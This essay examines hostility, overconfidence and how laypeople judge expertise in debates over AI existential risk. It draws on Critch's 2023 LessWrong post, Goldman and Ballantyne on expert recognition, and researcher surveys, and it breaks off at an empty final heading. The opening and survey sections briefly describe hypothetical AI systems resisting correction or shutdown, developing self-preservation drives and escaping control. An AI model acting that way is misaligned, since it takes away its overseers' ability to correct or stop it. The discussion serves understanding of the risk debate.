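# Hostility, Overconfidence and the Recognition of Experts in AI Safety Debates

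## The dispute over how AI safety advocates treated their critics

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The usual argument for taking it seriously is that engineers train these systems on large amounts of data, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully specify or check what aims the systems end up pursuing. A system that had the wrong aims and was more capable than people in most kinds of work would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not achieve its aims if people switched it off. Alignment is the work of preventing this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence is one that far surpasses them.

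AI safety advocates argue publicly that AI could end in catastrophe and that somebody must act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was warning about AI's dangers long before most computer scientists considered them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined later and had a different kind of standing, as two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. The writer jai recounts in a video script that Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak openly about the danger and said it was not clear "that we can solve this problem". Bengio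 published an essay the same month on how "rogue AIs" might arise, meaning autonomous systems that could catastrophically harm a large part of humanity.

The remaining winner, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, is the most prominent critic. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he called people who say AI is unsafe "naive" and argued that engineers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people overestimate how much AI systems understand. She and LeCun debated Tegmark and Bengio in public in June 2023. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, argue instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI companies already do, such as deploying biased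 systems and exploiting the workers who label their data.

For years critics could point out that few machine learning experts shared the advocates' fears. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* describes this as one of the main criticisms of the movement and says that Hinton and Bengio weakened it by speaking up. But laypeople who decide to trust the Turing Award winners now get conflicting answers. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* described one of the pair's online quarrels and concluded that even the most esteemed researchers disagree considerably about the risks and about whether current safety measures work. The prize committee also did not honour anyone for forecasting what the technology would do. With credentials on both sides, people who watch the argument have to look for other signs of expertise, and how each side treats the other is one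 of the few things a layperson can see directly.

### The exchange of May 2023

Andrew Critch (2023), an AI safety advocate, thought his own side had behaved badly. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on May 24, he asked for "more empathy" between the camps and singled out the treatment of LeCun.

Critch believed the danger was real. He had worked for about twelve years on reducing existential risk, including a period at Yudkowsky's institute, and he put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20%. He estimated a 15 to 25% chance that a single AI system would escape control and cause extinction. He gave about 50% to a slower route to extinction, in which many AI systems each obey their owners but people gradually lose control of the economy those systems run. His worry dated from 2010, when the machine learning professor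 Andrew Ng convinced him that AGI would arrive within their lifetimes. Ng later became known for comparing such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Critch recalled that years earlier he had found LeCun's views on AI thoughtful, and had often agreed with him that safety would depend on good laws as well as technical alignment. From roughly 2015 to 2020, he said, "numerous AI safety advocates were incredibly rude to LeCun", online and in private. By 2023 LeCun's public opinions on AGI and its risks seemed to Critch much lower in quality, and he blamed many of LeCun's "opponents" for lowering the quality of discourse around him. Critch did not think he had been rude himself, but he regretted not objecting sooner. He feared that the public would now do the same to Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

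Critch had a related complaint about the treatment of OpenAI. Because the company released its products and stated its plans openly, it gave critics more to attack than quieter laboratories did, and Critch thought the resulting pile-on would teach every company to disclose less. Unlike the mechanism he proposed for LeCun, this one does not depend on hurt feelings, since a company might disclose less simply to avoid criticism.

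In the same post, Critch accused Microsoft of "reckless deployment" and proposed that regulators bar it from training large AI models. This was severe criticism of conduct, with a reason given, rather than hostility, which means insult, ridicule, contempt or an attack on someone's motives. His suggestion that people outside the movement might agree that Microsoft "clearly don't know what they're doing" comes closer to hostility. He also criticised dismissiveness on his own side, writing that advocates who call researchers on bias and unfairness "near termist" were making the risk worse by splitting concerns that belong together. One reader replied that some of those researchers were themselves hostile to the idea of existential risk.

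In the sharpest reply, a commenter wrote that Critch gave LeCun "way too much credit". Advocates may have been hostile, the commenter argued, but that did not excuse repeating bad arguments after others had pointed out the flaws, or confidently announcing that there was nothing to worry about. In a second post, the commenter admitted that the first came from being upset, and attributed this to a fear of "losing the ability to distinguish people who are worth learning from", the "genuine experts", from people with a platform and an overconfident personality. If someone could lower the standard of debate as far as they liked and keep their reputation, outsiders would have no way to tell who the experts were. The commenter said the same of some AI safety advocates, and told advocates to stop making it needlessly hard for critics to keep an open mind. The commenter also thought the affair reflected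 badly on Meta and on how the media choose their experts.

Another participant proposed that two debates had become confused, one about who is blameworthy and one about what people should do from now on. The commenter sided with Critch on future conduct, arguing that rudeness is self-defeating when the aim is to persuade someone, though the matter is more complicated when that person is a bystander and not the opponent. The commenter thought people on both sides tended to be too rude for their own goals, and offered a personal example. The first draft of the commenter's own recent post was far more hostile than the final version, and the commenter would have published it if friends had not read it first. The commenter had since added a check for snark to a personal pre-posting checklist. The commenter declined to judge who was to blame, having mostly not read the discussions of 2015 to 2020.

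Someone else asked for representative or egregious examples of the public rudeness, but nobody in the thread gave one. Critch's passage quotes no insults and names nobody who made them, and he warned that his dates might be off by a year or two. Some of LeCun's arguments with advocates from that period are on record. *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more* preserves a 2019 exchange, also involving Bengio, over whether adequate safeguards would be easy or hard to build. One exchange cannot show how numerous advocates behaved over five years, and the private messages Critch mentioned are unavailable. The charge therefore rests on Critch's memory alone. He was well placed to observe the behavior and was criticizing his own side, which adds some credibility, but his account is still weak evidence for a claim about what changed another man's mind.

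Rudeness from critics toward safety advocates is easier to find. In a 2023 exchange reproduced in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, LeCun called the fear of a sudden, uncontrollable leap in AI ability "Yuddite-style", a pun on Yudkowsky and Luddite. A reader there thought the word "kinda rude".

The LessWrong thread later showed some of the behaviour it was discussing, when a commenter complaining of overconfidence made a confident error and was harshly rebuked. The commenter cited Yudkowsky's article in TIME that spring, which called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, as proof that he was overconfident and could not discuss AI without polarising people. The comment also claimed that he had advocated nuclear strikes. A reply said that he had not, and ended with "please stop lying". The commenter reread the article, found airstrikes and acts of war but no nuclear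 attack, and withdrew the claim while keeping the rest of the criticism. To another reader, dwelling on who would fire first looked like a deflection, because the article accepted a risk of nuclear retaliation, and the whole matter left this reader with a feeling of dread. The next reply dropped the accusing tone, conceded that the prospect was frightening, and explained why an enforced treaty differs from a surprise attack.

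### The claims inside the exchange

Critch's account of LeCun depends on the claim that hostility hardens its target. Attacks might make a person hold an opinion more firmly or defend it with worse reasons, and Critch was complaining about the second effect. His account is right only if LeCun's arguments did get worse, the rudeness came first, and they would not have worsened without it. The last condition is the hardest to establish because so much else changed between 2015 and 2023. AI went from a research field to a product that LeCun's employer was racing to build, and he was now addressing the general public as well as his colleagues. Either change could make a scientist's arguments blunter, even if nobody had insulted him.

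Hostility might also reduce the speaker's credibility with some audiences, even if the target's views never change. A commenter in the thread said that screenshots of an old Facebook post by Yudkowsky, which the commenter considered outrageous, had circulated on right-wing social media for years whenever his name came up. Many of the people sharing them were presumably never going to listen to him. The commenter, however, was a former admirer who had thought Yudkowsky a genius and found it easier to doubt his other opinions after that post. An experiment that measured only the average reaction to an insult could miss this kind of loss if the speaker's loyal supporters enjoyed the insult and everyone else thought less of him.

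Another concern is that listeners mistake confidence for expertise. If so, when two people make equally good arguments, listeners will rate the surer one as better informed, and will keep doing so even when they have some way to check. One participant in the thread avoided the flat assurances the commenter had in mind, predicting instead that the heads of the AI laboratories would find a way to express more concern about risk before the end of 2023, and inviting readers to say "wrong" if they did not. On May 30, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The newsletter *AI #14* covered the statement on June 1, directly after its item on Critch's post. A stranger can check a modest forecast with a deadline, but cannot check "there is nothing to worry about" or "everyone will die" until it is too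 late for the answer to be useful.

The same commenter worried that people could make bad arguments without damaging their reputations, and did not want to accept that. The commenter clearly thought less of LeCun, but Meta and journalists evidently still valued him, since he remained the company's chief AI scientist and gave frequent interviews. The commenter's criticism also assumes that advocates had refuted LeCun's arguments and that he repeated them regardless. LeCun could reply that he had heard the refutations and found them weak. An outsider who cannot judge the arguments cannot tell whether he was stubborn or reasonably unpersuaded, and so cannot tell whether he deserved to keep his reputation.

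Whether blame can be shared without excusing anyone depends partly on whether the amount of blame is fixed. If it is, any blame that Critch assigns to rude advocates reduces LeCun's share, and the complaint about "too much credit" follows. The commenter who separated the two debates didn't treat it as fixed, and was more open to adding blame to other parties than to removing it from LeCun. Critch's wording allows for this, since he never called LeCun blameless, but a story in which advocates act and LeCun merely reacts is easy to read as an excuse. The two commenters also disagreed about whether the question was worth asking. One doubted that arguing about blame was useful at all. The other thought it was the whole point, because the public can't make reputations reflect the quality of what people say if it never holds anyone responsible for a bad argument.

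## How an outsider can tell an expert from a confident non-expert

Someone who cannot follow the technical argument between LeCun and his opponents still has to decide how much to believe each of them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman's novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust them enough to settle the matter, and has to choose before there is time to become an expert. Goldman thought a novice could have good grounds for believing that one expert's reasons are better than the other's, even without knowing what most of those reasons are. He was disagreeing with another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind.

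Goldman defines experts as people who hold many true beliefs about a subject and have the skills to find true answers to new questions about it. Knowing slightly more than everyone else is not enough, since everyone else may be badly wrong. He also allows a weaker sense, which covers people who thoroughly know a field's evidence and state of opinion but have reached the wrong conclusions. Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about the danger from AI that they cannot both be largely right. At most one of them, and possibly neither, is an expert on that question in the strong sense, though both might be experts in the weak sense.

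### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice might look at: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, interests and biases, and track records.

Most of what experts argue about is esoteric, by which Goldman means that a novice cannot check whether it is true, and the novice is also badly placed to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But a novice can notice when one speaker offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other produces, and the other offers none in return. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and thinks it is a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise, because knowing more would explain the better performance. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce without knowing much. He cites the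 legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy where people can make money from it.

A novice can also mistake a bad rebuttal for a good one. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes a similar test and illustrates it with an imaginary dispute about evolution. A denialist claims that there are no fossils intermediate between one species and another, a palaeontologist lists a series leading from land mammals to whales, and the denialist repeats the claim. Anyone can see that the denialist hasn't answered. If the denialist had objected that two of the animals were reptiles, Anderson thinks a layperson would see that this was the kind of reply a rational answer requires, without knowing whether it was true. The objection is false, since both animals were mammals, so a layperson can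 use the test to spot people who ignore objections but not people who answer them wrongly.

The LessWrong commenter who said that LeCun kept repeating refuted arguments was accusing him of failing this test. To check the accusation, an outsider would have to read several years of exchanges, many of them on social media, where nobody has to reply. Someone who doesn't reply there may have no answer, or may have chosen to spend their time on something else. A staged debate reduces this ambiguity.

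Counting the experts on each side looks safer, but Goldman shows that it depends on how they came to agree. He uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. Here the evidence is that expert X believes hypothesis H. If expert Y believes it too, the ratio for both together is

[P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

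where P means "the probability that" and the upright line means "given that". With some invented numbers, say that X accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. The ratio is 4, and a novice who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. If Y is equally accurate and reached the conclusion separately, the ratio rises to 16 and the novice's confidence to 94%. But if Y agrees with X nine times in ten whether X is right or wrong, the second bracket is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the novice should stay at 80%. The same holds for any number of such followers. Goldman adds that a novice should not prefer creationists to evolutionary biologists even if the creationists were more numerous.

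John Pollock suggested in reply to Goldman that novices who know nothing about how experts influence each other may treat their opinions as independent. Goldman thinks this is too generous, because people who work in one field often get their opinions from the same third person. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions and argues that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Whoever is right, it is useful for an outsider to find out how people reached their view. A hundred advocates who uncritically adopted Yudkowsky's opinions would add little evidence beyond his own opinion, and the same is true of a hundred engineers who uncritically adopted LeCun's. Hinton's and Bengio's support was stronger evidence if they had weighed the arguments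 for themselves and could have rejected them.

Third-party appraisals include ratings, degrees and prizes. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered what those institutions already consider fundamental. He cites Robyn Dawes's argument that impressive credentials in the mental health professions hid doubtful expertise.

Evidence about interests is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman reports a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of papers sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun worked for a company that was building AI, which is a reason to treat his reassurances with some caution. Advocates at organisations that exist to reduce the danger benefit if it seems large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists leaders whose interests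 are harder to judge. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 to 25% while continuing to build the technology. Their warnings could hurt them commercially by inviting regulation, or help them by advertising how powerful their products are. Goldman thinks novices have most trouble with a bias that a whole field shares, such as when researchers exaggerate their evidence to attract funding.

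Alvin Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of expertise. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody there on that day will know. A novice can wait until a claim becomes checkable, find out who made it in advance, and infer that someone who is repeatedly right knows things that others don't. Luck is a poor explanation when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one drug that works. For AI, this method works only with smaller claims, such as what systems will be able to do by a certain date.

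### Anderson's test for ordinary citizens

Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman. She argues that laypeople can decide what to believe by judging whom to believe, and that this is "easy for anyone of ordinary education with access to the Web". Using global warming as her example, she proposes that citizens ask whether the speakers have relevant expertise, are honest, and handle evidence and objections responsibly, and whether the trustworthy experts agree.

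She ranks expertise from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists trained in other fields and scientists active in the right one, to leaders of the field and winners of its major prizes. Her signs of dishonesty include plagiarism, invented data, funding from people with a stake in the answer, persistently misrepresenting opponents' arguments, and falsely accusing opponents of dishonesty. The last two mean that some kinds of hostility count as evidence against the person who shows them. She treats evading peer review without good reason or refusing to share data as evidence that a scientist is irresponsible.

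These checks take more work than Anderson suggests. Few people learn in high school to spot fabricated data or find a review of the scientific literature, and a search engine will not reliably put the better source first. Global warming is a favourable example because climate scientists had reached a consensus that a citizen could look up. Where experts have not, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement. Suspending judgement on AI would be honest, but governments still have to choose between regulating and doing nothing. Her ranking does not help much either. In machine learning it places Hinton, Bengio and LeCun together at the top and the self-taught Yudkowsky near the bottom, and to use it, a citizen must already know that machine learning is the right field.

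### Which field's expertise counts

Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers ran trials and found that the doses didn't work. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Pauling as a leading example of experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert as someone with enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Titles and degrees show social standing, which often goes with expertise but isn't the same thing.

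Trespassing is easy to recognise when a chemist prescribes medicine. It is harder to recognise on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields, such as whether AI will cause human extinction. Machine learning researchers know how AI systems are trained and what tends to go wrong. Security specialists know how defences fail against an intelligent opponent. Forecasters have practice in turning incomplete evidence into probabilities, and philosophers have long studied what it is to have a goal and whether arguments about hypothetical agents hold. LeCun is close to his own field when he argues that engineers could hard-wire safe objectives into an AI, but whether every competing company would adopt his design is a question about institutions, which is well outside his field. Hinton's estimate of about a 50% chance of catastrophe also requires knowledge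 of institutions.

Ballantyne examines three defences that a trespasser might offer and thinks they seldom work. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. He accepts this for astrology but warns that researchers dismiss neighbouring fields far too readily. A critic who ignores the alignment literature would need to show that it is as empty as astrology. Another defence is that the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive. This is hard to believe when informed people still disagree, which is a problem for anyone who puts the risk near 0% or 100%.

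Ballantyne expects that experts who judge questions outside their field will most often defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over. In an old experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when an underwater target was moved to a new depth. The new task was very similar to the old one, and psychologists find much less transfer between dissimilar tasks. In another study, about three quarters of pupils gave a number when asked how old a ship's captain was, given 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. They were applying a skill from arithmetic lessons where it had no use. Professional historians did better than high-school students at reconstructing a battle from conflicting documents, and specialists in American history did better than the other historians. Ballantyne concludes that experts who enter a second field should gain expertise in it,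 restrict themselves to narrower questions, or work with somebody who knows what they don't.

*What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) argues that a good account must explain what is wrong even when trespassers don't realise they are trespassing, whereas Ballantyne mostly discusses people who do. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* takes a fairly optimistic view of courtrooms, where judges and jurors can often recognise the problem from a witness's credentials and track record. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, which is the most serious objection for AI. If the experts on extinction are the people who study alignment, most critics are trespassers, but if they are the people who build AI, many advocates are. Each camp can define the field so that its own members count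 as the experts, and a novice has no independent definition to compare.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

Anderson tells citizens to look for surveys of experts, and to ask whether the questions were biased and the sample representative. Katja Grace led the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that people underrate it because they misunderstand its methods. The 2023 round reached 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered one version of the question about human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers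 put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

So by 2023 it was wrong to claim either that AI researchers saw no danger or that they expected catastrophe. The answer also depends on who is asked. When *Views on AI Existential Risk* put a similar question to people attending an event at Harvard, the mean answer was 50.5%. The paper attributes the difference partly to the kind of person who chooses to attend, along with changes in the wording and the two years of AI progress in between.

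*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection, framing and anchoring on suggested numbers as general weaknesses of expert surveys. It also reports that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The researchers may have learned from events, or they may have kept to an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same panel of experts repeatedly, which should help to distinguish between these explanations and identify which experts update their forecasts well.

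*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 AI models and still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 as its human baseline. The models' answers shouldn't count as 241 more opinions, because companies train the models on overlapping collections of human writing. The models may therefore resemble the followers in Goldman's example.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to measure how much researchers know about the arguments for risk, which the evidence above does not show. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. He asked how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the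 same means, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

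Many people were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms. About 43% did not know "empirical risk minimisation", a standard way of describing what training does. The safety researchers knew slightly less machine learning than the others, so each group had gaps, but the safety group contained only about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. For example, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation.

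Field found that people who knew AI safety concepts worried more about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does. His evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was -0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, just as believers in astrology presumably know more of its vocabulary than astronomers do.

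Field also had each participant read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the warnings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, but the result does not support the idea that critics would change their minds if they heard the arguments. His survey does support the narrower point that people with careers in machine learning may not know the case for AI risk. An outsider should ask critics whether they have read that case, and ask advocates whether they have read about machine learning.

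### How readers weigh a critic's expertise and interests

In three experiments reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether laypeople use such information when they have it. Each participant read 16 invented news articles of about 50 words, with headlines taken from real papers in *Nature* and *Science*. In each article, a scientist made a claim, and the final sentence reported that somebody else called the findings debatable. The researchers used a 2 × 2 design, varying whether this dissenter worked in the relevant field and whether they had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. Job titles stayed the same, so that a professor in the field competed with a professor from outside it. Participants rated their trust in the original scientist and their belief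 in the claim from 0 to 10.

| Sample | Trust in the scientist: dissenter from relevant field / other field | Belief in the claim: dissenter from relevant field / other field | Effect of dissenter's vested interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 psychology students | 5.83 / 6.54 | 5.54 / 6.19 | Trust rose from 6.05 to 6.32, belief from 5.67 to 6.06 |
| 110 people online, 22 nationalities | 6.03 / 6.55 | 5.94 / 6.24 | No significant effect on either |
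| 105 Australians online | 6.55 / 7.05 | 6.37 / 6.83 | No significant effect on either |

Readers in every sample trusted the scientist more, by 0.5 to 0.7 points, when the dissenter came from another field. This effect appeared only among readers who scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning. Vested interests made a small difference among the students and no detectable difference in the other two groups. The researchers suggest this may be because the students had training in research methods.

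In the third experiment, the researchers also asked how much readers trusted the dissenter. Relevant expertise raised trust from 3.39 to 5.52, and a vested interest lowered it from 4.95 to 3.96. Readers had therefore noticed the vested interest and trusted the dissenter less, but they did not restore the other scientist's credibility to match. If the same happens with AI, a company's spokesperson could damage a researcher's standing even among readers who distrust the spokesperson.

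There are good reasons not to rely on that inference. Every article contained a dissenter, so the experiments cannot show how far disagreement lowers trust compared with no disagreement, although van Antwerpen and colleagues write as if they did. The topics were neutral, such as how high a bird flies on moonlit nights, and readers had no side to defend. The dissenters gave no arguments and insulted nobody. Most importantly, the articles stated each professor's field, and it was obvious which field was relevant. Readers of a quarrel about AI have to work that out for themselves, and the two sides tell them different things.

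### How a cue loses its value

A cue is any observable sign that an audience uses to judge expertise, such as a credential or a patient answer to an objection. Confidence is also a cue, so it matters whether confident people know more. Goldman's arithmetic applies to cues as well as to expert opinions, and it lets us state precisely the LessWrong commenter's fear of losing the ability to recognise genuine experts.

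Suppose, for illustration, that half the people speaking about a subject are experts, and that 80% of experts answer objections patiently in public, compared with 20% of non-experts. The likelihood ratio is 4, so an outsider who sees someone answer patiently should be 80% confident that the person is an expert. Now suppose public exchanges turn hostile and many experts stop taking part, so that only 40% of them answer patiently in public. The ratio falls to 2 and the outsider's confidence to 67%, even though the experts are as knowledgeable as before. If non-experts then learn to imitate the patient manner and 40% of them also answer this way, the ratio falls to 1, and seeing a patient answer leaves the outsider's confidence at the initial 50%.

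The proportion of speakers who are experts matters as much as the cue. If only one speaker in ten were an expert, then even with the original rates of patient answers, 80% for experts and 20% for non-experts, an outsider who saw a patient answer should be only 31% confident that the speaker was an expert.

Withdrawal also makes silence harder to interpret. At the start, someone who does not answer objections has a 20% chance of being an expert, so an outsider can reasonably stop considering their view. After the experts withdraw, the chance is 43%, because many of the people who stay silent are now experts who are tired of responding.

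## What hostility does to an audience

The calculations above assume that hostility makes some experts stop taking part. Hostility may also change how an audience judges the experts who keep talking. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested this in experiments, mostly with arguments about health, food and climate, but they did not all study the same kind of rudeness.

### Criticism, hostility and dismissal

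The table gives invented examples of how an opponent might respond to an engineer who argues in public that developers can make AI safe by hard-wiring its objectives.

| Response | Example | Hostile? | Answers the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe criticism | "This plan fails, because nobody knows how to write an objective without harmful loopholes." | No | Yes |
| Insult | "You are a fool." | Yes | No |
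| Ridicule | "Lovely. Perhaps you could hard-wire it to bring us tea as well." | Yes | No |
| Attack on motive | "You only say that because your company sells AI." | Yes | No |
| Dismissal | "I respect your work, but I don't think this idea needs discussing." | No | No |

Insult, ridicule and attacks on motive are hostile because they encourage the audience to think less of the engineer. Severe criticism may hurt just as much, but it gives the engineer points to answer. Dismissal means rejecting a view without answering the reasons for it, which a speaker can do politely.

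Real replies often combine these. If an opponent calls the engineer a fool and then correctly explains why the plan fails, the reply is hostile but does not dismiss the argument. A listener should give the explanation as much weight as if it had come without the insult. A polite refusal to engage is harder to classify because it depends on the reason. Someone who declines a debate because the idea is supposedly beneath discussion has dismissed it, but someone who declines for lack of time and says nothing about who is right has not.

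A person can also evade an argument while appearing to take part in it. In a 2010 LessWrong post, Yudkowsky called this "logical rudeness", a term he took from the philosopher Peter Suber. He described a conversation with someone who planned to build AGI within five years without working on safety. This person first said that any AI would automatically be ethical. When Yudkowsky seemed to be winning on that point, the person switched, without conceding it, to saying that safety research was clearly too hard. When Yudkowsky attacked that claim, the person went back to the first one. It is fair to have two independent reasons for a conclusion, but logically rude never to admit that one of them has failed. People can do this politely, so an audience that judges only manners will miss it.

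Attacks on motive are the hardest to judge because a person's interests are sometimes good evidence, as Goldman and Anderson both argue. Anyone can check that LeCun worked for a company building AI, but saying that he did not believe his own reassurances would be an accusation about his state of mind, which is much harder to support. Speakers can blur this difference. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes experiments by researchers who suspected that an abusive personal attack seems less unreasonable when it resembles a legitimate challenge to someone's authority.

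Most experimenters do not separate these kinds of hostility. They compare a calmer version of a text with an "aggressive" one, which may combine anger, disrespect and personal attacks. Their results therefore show the effect of the combination, and seldom show which element caused it.

### What an aggressive speaker loses

König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, showed people a scientific debate online. They varied whether one debater spoke neutrally or aggressively, and whether he was introduced as a scientist or a lobbyist. The neutral speaker complained of "methodological mistakes", while the aggressive one used words like "really dumb". Viewers trusted the aggressive speaker less, found his information less credible and felt they had learned less from the debate.

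The lobbyist label made viewers trust the speaker less but did not change how credible they found his information. A speaker's bad temper did make them doubt the information. This is strange, because a lobbyist's job gives him a reason to slant the facts, while a bad-tempered scientist can still be accurate.

That experiment varied only one debater's style, but Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues made both sides rude in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (2021). They asked 222 student teachers in Germany to imagine that their school was deciding whether to buy a vocabulary program, and to read a newspaper article in which two scientists argued about it. The article had a civil and an uncivil version, both with the same arguments. For the uncivil version, the researchers changed the verbs and added adverbs, so that a scientist who "replied" in the civil version "retorted aggressively" in the uncivil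 one.

Readers of the uncivil version rated the pair's integrity at 4.05 out of 7, compared with 4.76 for the neutral version, and their benevolence at 4.05, compared with 4.77. These are drops of 0.65 and 0.76 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Psychologists usually treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Perceived expertise fell much less, from 5.06 to 4.79 (d = 0.27), and this drop was only just statistically significant.

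Support for the program hardly differed, averaging 63 out of 100 after the neutral article and 62 after the uncivil one. Readers of the uncivil article were far more likely to think that the scientists had a personal conflict, but both groups were about equally likely to say that the two were relying on different research. So the rudeness damaged the scientists' reputation for decency without hiding what they disagreed about. The rudeness was mild, however, because participants read a journalist's description of aggressive behaviour and never saw an actual insult. They also had no stake in the software, which was for an imaginary school.

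Shupei Yuan, a communication researcher, has run several experiments on how readers respond to scientists who write aggressively. *Does being a jerk work?* (Yuan, Besley and Lou, 2018) found in two studies of science blogging that aggression made the scientist less likeable but might improve how readers rated the quality of the message. *Talking aggressively about GMOs?* (Yuan and Besley, 2018) tested a scientist's arguments about genetically modified food on samples of 229 and 268 people, and found that aggression lowered both likeability and perceived quality, whether the scientist was a man or a woman. The loss of likeability is therefore the more dependable result, while the effect on perceived quality may depend on the topic and the wording.

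Yuan explains these effects by expectancy violation, in which a speaker breaks the audience's assumptions about how such a person should behave. Readers expect scientists to be civil, and when one isn't, they start judging the scientist instead of the message. Some readers may also experience reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be taking away their freedom to decide. In an experiment with 423 people, reported in *It's Global Warming, Stupid*, Yuan found that more aggressive blogging about climate change provoked both expectancy violation and reactance.

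In 2023, Yuan and Colin Kuehl tested whether aggression changes what people intend to do, in two experiments that Torres Vera describes in *Do climate change communications need more f***ing aggression?* In one, people read an article about water shortages in California that was either aggressive ("Face the damning facts, people!") or calm ("Please face the facts") and blamed either the public or politicians. The other used a more representative American sample and dealt with climate change in general. The results were mixed, but aggression tended to make people less willing to take steps such as replacing a lawn or signing a petition. It made no difference who was blamed. But when readers did not find the aggression inappropriate, it could make them more willing to change their own behaviour.

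If this explanation is right, a sarcastic remark about AI would count against a Turing Award winner more than against an anonymous poster who made the same remark. Yudkowsky's sarcasm would count little against him among regular readers, who know his style, and more among people reading him for the first time. But even regular readers disagreed about the tone of his deliberately condescending dialogue on AI forecasting. One found that it made the ideas harder to take seriously, while another thought it made a long text more entertaining and so easier to read.

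There are two reasons for caution about Yuan's explanation. Readers judged whether the style was appropriate after reading the article, so those who disliked the writer for another reason may have called the style inappropriate. The calm climate article also included the word "please", so some of the difference may come from added courtesy rather than aggression. *Understanding the Effects of Aggressive and Polite Communication Styles* (Yuan, 2017) makes this second point about earlier research and adds a neutral version to separate the harm of aggression from any benefit of politeness.

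### What an attack does to the target's credibility

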